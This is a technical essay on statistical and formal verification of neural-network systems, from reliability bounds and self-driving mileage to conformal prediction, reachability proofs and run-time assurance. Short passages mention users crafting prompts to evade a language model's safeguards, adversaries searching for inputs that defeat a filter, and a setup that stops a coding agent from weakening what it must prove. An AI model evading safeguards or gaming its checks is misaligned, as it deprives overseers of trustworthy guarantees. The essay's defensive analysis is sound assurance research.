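Neural network verifiers cannot yet handle a large language model, but a tester can run the model on a thousand inputs and count the bad answers. Statistical testing treats a program as a black box, so the size of the network inside affects only how much computation the tests take. The main difficulties are that the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the tester sampled the inputs, and that a strict bound requires many samples.

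### The bound from a clean record

The 3/n rule for a test without failures comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that a program with failure rate p passes n independent tests, to 5%. Solved exactly, this gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives 0.299% and the shortcut gives 0.3%. One failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

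The 95% confidence means that a program whose failure rate exceeds the bound has at most a 5% chance of producing such a record. The probability that this particular program meets the bound also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

### Failure rates too low to test

The most quoted requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. By the 3/n rule, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years running a single copy of the system. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. That fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours, a thirtieth of what the test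 needs, so every aircraft would retire long before the fleet had flown enough hours to show that the system met the requirement.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined the obvious ways around this. Running many copies at once helps too little. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

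Another way is to extrapolate with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the drop in failure rate as testers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli extended the fitted line and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to show up. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

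Redundancy doesn't remove the need for lengthy testing, because the redundant versions can't be assumed to fail independently. Suppose three teams each write the program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But the chance of a joint failure must itself be below the target, and measuring it directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Where researchers could measure joint failures, the failures were not independent. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. There is little reason to expect three versions written by copies of the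 same coding agent to do better.

Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a probability. If an observer with no prior knowledge watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the odds of another t₀ hours are even. To be confident of much more than that, the observer must have had good reasons before the test started. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

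### Miles on the road

Cars have a less demanding target, because human drivers crash fairly often. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel before their death rate could be compared with that figure.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
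|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first figure is 3 divided by the number of deaths per mile with human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

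Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered the first of these distances, reporting over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The mileage alone does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles would have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's published tables combine deaths with serious injuries. There is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes in that combined category than human drivers. In the 220.6 million miles through March, it had 94% fewer such crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, which works out to about three crashes against an expected 50. Even the upper 95% confidence limit for three crashes, about 7.8, is far below 50.

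Waymo's table lists a 100% reduction in Austin, where the cars had no such crash in 15.8 million miles. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.19 per million miles, slightly above the human benchmark of 0.17, so the Austin record alone doesn't show that the cars are safer there. In Los Angeles, the cars had none in 51.8 million miles, which is enough to put the upper bound below the human benchmark.

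### What prior evidence buys

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use evidence from before the test. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution for something like deaths per mile, and when the test produces few or no failures, the arbitrary parts of the prior can determine the answer.

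Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to cars. The assessor states that, with probability θ, the unknown failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε, and that it is certainly no lower than some tiny physical limit. Of the infinitely many priors that fit these statements, the method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident that the rate meets the required bound p.

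When the test has produced no failures, this worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, the least favourable place the first statement allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ at p itself, or just above it, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. In the first case, the driving only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of it comes from the initial belief. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is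 lower than the goal. Deaths during testing greatly increase the mileage needed. To claim a rate 20% lower than the human one after 43 deaths, the assessor who starts at 90% needs 79 billion miles, while the classical method needs 5 billion.

The argument therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems that passed similar verification, supported by simulation. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, if a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, an observer with no prior knowledge of the method should expect it to succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes without a failure. Here a success means a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and confirming one by testing would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

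The argument is more convincing for a small conventional backup, such as a subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a component by ordinary methods, and there could be a track record of similar ones. This is probably the best use of the approach, since a proof about the backup can reduce the amount of testing the whole system needs.

An assessment is also conservative only for a particular measure. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, can be overoptimistic for another. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore derives a separate worst case for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

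### Conformal prediction

Some components can be useful without always being right, provided they report their uncertainty reliably. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, makes a trained model return a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For example, if a network classifies objects in camera images as pedestrians, cyclists or posts, and its users accept an error rate α of 10%, the set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

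1. The engineers set aside n = 99 labelled images that nobody used for training.
2. They give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, the system returns every label whose score would be at most 0.85, meaning every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives "pedestrian" 60%, "cyclist" 30% and "post" 10%, the answer is "pedestrian or cyclist".

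If the new image and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them, then the new image's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. The same proof gives coverage of at least 1 − α for any n and α.

The argument holds for any network. A poor network gets the same coverage by returning larger sets, and a useless one may return every label every time. Very small error rates again require enormous amounts of data. With α = 10⁻⁹ and fewer than about a billion calibration images, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the system has to return every label.

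The guarantee is also an average. If nine tenths of the images show daylight and the sets contain the true label for 95% of them, coverage at night could be as low as 45% and the overall figure would still be 90%. Vovk, and later Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, proved that no method can promise 90% coverage for each individual input unless it makes assumptions about the data or returns sets too large to be useful. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but they have to identify the groups in advance and collect data for each one. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, 2025) extends this approach to overlapping groups and to a chosen family of changes in the inputs, though a richer family generally means larger sets.

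The 90% coverage is also an average over calibration sets. With a single set of 99 images, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 999 images by about one.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also provide the local robustness guarantees that neural network verifiers struggle to prove for large networks. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to do this with randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

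Suppose f returns "cat" on a fraction p of all noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Then g returns "cat" for every image within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and distance is the ordinary Euclidean kind, the square root of the summed squared changes. The formula comes from considering the worst possible f. Moving the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The share labelled "cat" falls fastest if f divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and even then it only falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). That stays above one half until d reaches R.

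The exact value of p is unknown, so the certifier uses the 3/n rule to estimate a lower bound from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is 2.75σ. If all of 100,000 copies are, R is 4.0σ, so 100 times the computation increases the radius by less than 50%. At one millisecond per run, the larger sample takes 100 seconds for one image.

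With σ = 0.25 and colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the smaller sample gives a radius of 0.69. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values, this covers any change of up to three steps out of 255 in every value at once. For an image with 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than half a step per value, because many tiny changes add up to a large distance. Still, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, using a network far beyond what complete verifiers could handle at the time.

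The certificate applies only to g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f to save time has no guarantee. Deploying g requires many runs of f per prediction. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the image, so f makes more mistakes.

This method's advantage over the others here is that the certifier generates the noise, so the samples are independent and the bound holds even against an attacker who picks the worst image within the radius. Road tests and conformal sets rely on samples collected from the world, which may not be independent.

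### When the samples mislead

The independence of tests is often doubtful. A car that drives into fog may make a series of mistakes, and tests that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. At first, each success raises confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. After enough successes, confidence starts to fall, because an extremely long clean record makes it more likely that the tests are too easy or that the test oracle is missing failures.

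If the software might be completely free of faults, confidence in it avoids this decline but levels off. When an assessor assigns a prior probability θ that the software is perfect and φ that successive results are positively correlated, the upper limit on confidence is close to θ/(θ + φ). With θ = 70% and φ = 10%, the assessor can never be more than about 87.5% confident, however long the tests run.

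Operational records can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, but many logs record both only as failures. They found that an assessor who tries to treat such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with a detailed log, assessors need an oracle, meaning a way to determine whether each decision was correct. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to simulate what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was right.

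After a change of city or software version, how much the old evidence counts depends on how certain the assessor is that the change made safety no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. When a coding agent changes a program several times a day, most of the operating record is lost unless someone shows that each change did no harm.

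*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves to an easier environment, where 9% of scenarios are difficult instead of 14%. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new environment, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old environment raises it to 89.9%, close to a limit that depends largely on the prior assumptions. Engineers can adjust conformal prediction in a comparable way by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more common in the new setting. To do this, they need to know how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed, and the relation between inputs and correct answers must stay the same.

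Tuning on the test set invalidates the guarantee even if nothing in the world changes. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If a developer tries 100 such programs on independent test sets and keeps one that passes, the chance that at least one will pass is over 99%. Setting the error allowance for each program at 0.05% instead of 5% fixes this, but loosens the bound on the failure rate to 7.6/n for n tests. Repeated attempts by a coding agent against one test suite are harder to correct for, because each attempt can depend on earlier results.

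The average failure rate is nearly irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs. A filter that fails on one message in a million is excellent for ordinary traffic but may be worthless against someone who can search for such a message and send it repeatedly.

### Bounds for language-model outputs

The 3/n bound applies directly to a language model if its users' prompts resemble the test prompts and somebody can judge the answers. But 10,000 harmless answers show only that the failure rate is below 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles a billion prompts a day could produce 300,000 harmful answers daily.

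Conformal methods can limit how often a language model's answers contain factual errors. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split an answer into separate claims, score the model's confidence in each, and delete those below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold so that everything left is correct with a chosen probability. They reached a probability of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. Deleting the whole answer would also satisfy the guarantee, so how much text remains matters as much as the percentage. At those levels, 10% to 20% of answers may still contain an error, and the guarantee is again an average over questions like those in the calibration set.

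For rarer and more serious behaviour, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces a harmful answer, which can be far too small to show up in a few samples. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts and extend the trend. The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. They are much more informative than a count of zero failures, but they provide no guaranteed bound and rely on the trend continuing, as reliability growth models did. They also assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, but users trying to get around the model's safeguards have good reason to write different kinds of prompts.

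## Verifying a whole system that contains a neural network

Nobody can specify a pedestrian detector directly, so Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed starting from a requirement for the whole car and working out what the detector must get right. This requires a mathematical model of everything around the network. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as four repeating steps. A sensor turns the state of the world into an observation such as an image, a network estimates the state from that observation, a controller chooses an action, and the laws of motion determine the next state. Engineers usually know the controller and the laws of motion, so the first two steps are the difficult ones. The system is a closed loop, in which its actions change the inputs it receives next, so a small steering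 error can lead to a camera view on which the network makes a larger error.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states, and checks that none of the states in it is unsafe. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller changes this offset by u = −x/2, so the next offset is x + u = x/2. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within half a metre after one step and within a millimetre after ten.

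Interval arithmetic gives a much wider range because it ignores the fact that u always opposes x. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and interval arithmetic puts their sum between −1.5 and 1.5. Each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the error multiplies, and after ten steps the computed range extends 58 metres either side of the centre. Verifiers for a single network lose such relations too, but they analyse only one pass through it, so the overestimate isn't fed into another step.

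Tools reduce the error by using more informative descriptions than intervals. A Taylor model, for example, consists of a polynomial in the starting state and a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the lane example, it would record exactly that the offset after k steps is the starting offset divided by 2ᵏ. Tools can also split the starting set into pieces and analyse each separately. Both methods take computing time, and neither works well when a controller switches abruptly. If the controller steers left from some reachable states and right from others, the tool has to follow both branches, and the number of branches can double at every step.

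### Neural controllers at ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools of this kind. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In each benchmark, a small network controls a machine whose equations of motion are given. The network reads the machine's state directly rather than through a camera.

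| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | Unknown | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
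| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

For ten of the 12 benchmarks, at least one tool found either a proof or a violation. One of the ten concerns aircraft collision avoidance, where the tools assumed a fixed rule for the pilot's response instead of covering every response the specification allows. CORA proved the eleventh, a pole balanced on a cart, only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width. No tool solved the twelfth, spacecraft docking. Its simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set explodes over time. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The set of solved problems had barely changed since 2025.

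These systems are small, with at most 12 state variables, networks of at most a thousand neurons, and benchmarks covering at most 40 seconds. Even so, CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Training made a large difference in the navigation task. CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on sets of states rather than single points, about 180 times faster than the standard one.

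Results from the fourth tool, immrax, inadvertently showed how much a verdict depends on the model of the system. The other three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The immrax team modelled the controller as reacting continuously, and under that model the same network violates the specification.

### Guarantees without a time limit

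A proof about the first five seconds is of limited use for a car that drives for hours. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. In the lane example, offsets of up to 1 metre form such a set, because one step takes any of them to at most half a metre. Checking one step from every state in the set therefore covers all later steps.

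For motion in continuous time, there is no single next step to check. A barrier certificate solves this with a function B that assigns a number to each state. If the state x changes at the rate f(x), these conditions are sufficient:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 for every state, which means that B never rises as the system moves

A system that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state.

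A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and braking at a constant rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. A natural choice is therefore B = v²/(2a) − d, the distance the car needs minus the distance it has. While the car brakes, v falls at the rate a and d falls at the rate v, so B changes at the rate −v + v = 0. A car that has enough room when it starts braking therefore has enough room until it stops.

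Finding B is usually the hard part. Physics suggests it here, but for more complex systems researchers search among polynomials or train a neural network to serve as B. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a network is itself opaque and unverified. The network can support a guarantee only if a verifier checks that it satisfies the conditions on B.

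### A contract for the braking car

The braking proof assumes that the controller receives the exact distance d, but a perception system only estimates it. An assume-guarantee contract can separate the perception system from the controller. Such a contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. The controller's contract assumes that the distance estimate is off by at most e and guarantees that the car stops in time. Peper and colleagues use the term perception contract for an accuracy bound that is enough to verify the whole loop.

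Suppose the controller reads the estimated distance D every T seconds and then either holds its speed or brakes fully until the next reading. It brakes whenever

D ≤ v²/(2a) + vT + e.

If the controller does not brake, the true distance is at least D − e, which is more than v²/(2a) + vT. The car covers vT before the next reading, so it still has more than its stopping distance left. If the controller brakes, B stays constant. In both cases B remains at or below zero, so the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

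At 20 metres per second, with a = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is 25 metres and the car covers 2 metres between readings. With e = 3 metres, it must brake when the estimate is 30 metres or less. The perception system's specification is therefore that, at this speed, the estimate must not exceed 30 metres whenever an obstacle is within 27 metres. Only overestimates are dangerous, because underestimates merely cause unnecessary braking. Engineers could allow a less accurate detector with e = 10 metres, but the car would then brake at an estimate of 37 metres and stop for many things it would never have hit.

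The contract is still hard for the detector to meet. If the network misses a pedestrian entirely, its estimate is in effect infinite, which no choice of e allows for. The proof also depends on the brakes and the road. On a wet surface where the braking deceleration a falls to 4 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres, and the car can hit the obstacle even with a perfect camera.

### Infinite-time proofs with Vehicle

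When a network has only a few meaningful inputs, both halves of the argument can be proved. Daggitt and colleagues developed Vehicle, a language in which engineers write a network's specification once. Vehicle translates the specification into a training objective, queries for the neural network verifier Marabou, and definitions for the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Marabou proves that the network meets the specification, and a person uses one of the assistants to prove that any function meeting it keeps the whole system safe.

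Their first example is a car in a crosswind. The wind's strength changes by at most 1 unit per step, the position sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the road extends 3 units either side of its centre line. At each step, the network receives the latest sensor reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The specification requires that whenever both readings are within ±3.25,

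|c + 2s − r| < 1.25.

The ideal correction is thus r − 2s, and the network's output must differ from it by less than 1.25. In the equations of motion, the old position, velocity and wind cancel, so the next position depends only on the network's deviation, the two sensor errors (at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75) and the latest change in the wind (at most 1). These add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road and the argument applies again at the next step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in all four assistants.

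The same calculation shows a weakness in the world model, which sets no limit on the car's sideways velocity. Because the old wind cancels, the theorem holds even if the wind strengthens by 1 unit at every step forever. A real car could not keep increasing its sideways velocity to compensate, and would eventually be blown off the road.

In the second example, a network in a medical device chooses drug doses from five readings, including the patient's temperature, weight and current drug concentration. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe level. The specification requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stay within that level. The proof assumes that each dose passes its peak before the next is given. What remains of earlier doses can then only fall, so the total never exceeds the sum that the specification limits. The Rocq proof takes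 about 1,200 lines and covers any number of doses. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first infinite-time safety proof in a general-purpose proof assistant for a neural controller in a continuous physical system. The proof's world model treats the patient as a single volume of blood, and they trained the small network to show that the specification can be met.

The proof assistants accept Marabou's result without checking it, so both Marabou and Vehicle belong to the trusted base. Using verifiers that produce proofs could remove Marabou from that base.

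### Measuring the perception error

Marabou cannot prove a distance bound for a camera network, because the relevant images have no formal definition. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead treat the camera and network together as a source of the true value plus an unknown error. They bound that error by applying conformal prediction to measured errors, then run a reachability analysis that allows any error within the bound.

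The bound must hold throughout a run, not just for one image. A simple way to achieve this is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. With 5% for a run of 90 steps, each step gets less than 0.06%, and the resulting bounds are very loose. Geng and colleagues observed that the error depends more on where the system is than on how long it has been running. Their method therefore works by region:

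1. It divides the state space into regions and gives each a share of the 5%. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries, using separate data.
2. For each calibration run and region, it records the largest perception error that occurred while the system was in that region.
3. It sorts these errors and picks the one at the position that conformal prediction prescribes. With 1,500 runs and seven equal shares, this is the 1,491st smallest.
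4. The reachability analysis uses each region's bound whenever the system might be in that region.

The chance that any region's bound fails during a run is at most the sum of the shares. A new run therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within the computed sets throughout.

They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred 400-by-600-pixel images. With seven regions, the reachable sets over 90 steps were 21% smaller in total than the best result from time-varying bounds, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The second system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser range readings to take a corner in 50 steps. Its reachable sets were less than 1% smaller, and the guaranteed distance from the walls rose from 20 to 21 centimetres. The method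 helps when errors are concentrated in a few places, but the gain on the more realistic system is slight.

The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are exactly right and new runs start from the same distribution and encounter the same kind of perception errors as the calibration runs. Even then, one run in 20 may leave the computed sets, and each run lasts only a few seconds. Reducing this to one in 1,000 with seven equal regions would require about 7,000 calibration runs per region, and each region's bound would be the largest error in all of its runs.

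### Mixing proofs and tests in ScenicProver

Different parts of a system often suit different verification methods. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that accepts Lean proofs, simulation tests and stated assumptions as evidence for contracts, and calculates what the combined evidence implies. Each piece of evidence supplies a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds, and a confidence level for that bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, and the tool multiplies the two confidence levels to get the confidence in this combined bound.

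Their main example is an emergency braking system that estimates the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The camera has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within e of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the third reading is. A proof therefore covers every scene in which both guarantees apply, even if the camera is completely wrong.

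Those scenes make up 35% of the total, so the tool can spend all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours it established, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, it established only 91.55% in the same time, which the combined method beat within 15 minutes. For a simulated drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% with guarantees and 99.61% without. Vin and colleagues wrote the car's Lean proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, the coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generated the theorem statements, so the agent could not weaken what it had to prove, and Lean checked the proofs.

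The braking result still allows a violation in one scene out of 18. It also assumes that full braking slows the car as intended in 99% of cases, so more simulation could not raise the total above 99%. The method is meant for systems with learned components, but the camera in this example is a formula that adds a little random noise to the true distance. A real network's errors could be much larger and occur together. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

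### Guaranteed safe AI

All of these methods combine a model of the world, a specification and some way of showing that the system meets the specification in that model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making this the basis for the safety of advanced AI in general. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia are among the paper's 17 authors. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee from three components:

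- a world model, which predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those predictions are
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit

The world model lets the specification cover outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only relate an AI's inputs to its outputs, so it can't check whether advice harms someone, because that depends on what happens after the AI gives it.

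Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 2 is a learned model that people can test against scientific theories, and level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The proof about the maximum of a list comes close to level 5 because it covers only what happens inside the computer.

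The main objection is that a verifier can prove a system safe only in a model of the world, which nobody can prove is accurate. The danger is especially clear when that model is a learned simulator. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) warns that an error in such a simulator can spread to every system trained in it and every certification based on it, and argues that deployers must show the simulator is valid before using it.

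Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

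The first reply is correct, but it makes the guarantee depend on showing that ε is very small. A system that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. To keep the probability at 99% for that hour, ε must be below about one in 3.6 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 11 million independent steps without a model error, drawn from the conditions the system will operate in. The second reply seems weaker. A dangerous plan has to work only once, in circumstances the planner can choose, whereas the world model has to be right about everything the AI might do. The third reply is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be useful.

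People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to cover all of them. If the set is too small, the proof misses what someone actually does. If it is large enough to be safe, the verifier may find that almost any action by the AI could lead to harm. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another comment calls the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". Some criticism goes too far. When a critic claimed that the proposal's supporters promise zero failures, Martinez Suñe pointed out that a specification may itself allow a small probability of harm.

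The systems researchers have built since 2024 apply the proposal to narrow tasks. ScenicProver and Vehicle have all three components, but their world models of a braking car, a drone, a crosswind and a drug are handwritten. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model and measure its error as they go, but this is still largely a research agenda. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on an expert meeting in March 2026 and describes both formal specifications and scalable verification for such systems as open problems.

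Peper and colleagues test whether a model built in one environment still applies in another. They use runs from the first environment to build a model that gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, and a model checker computes the lowest probability of a safe run that these ranges allow. They then collect runs in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability that its behaviour falls within the ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that the model still applies and, if it does, at least a 99% chance that a run is safe. In their experiments, which included a camera-based Mountain Car, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. It needs data from the new environment before deployment, so it cannot detect changes after deployment. For that reason, Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able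 to monitor the world model's assumptions while the system runs.

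## Run-time checks around an unverified component

The closed-loop proofs for vehicles and other machines all required the network to meet some specification, or at least to have a measured bound on its errors. Run-time assurance requires neither, because only the small mechanism that can veto or replace the network's actions needs a proof.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for machines is Simplex, which combines an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified and a switch that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes Simplex the run-time layer of its research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

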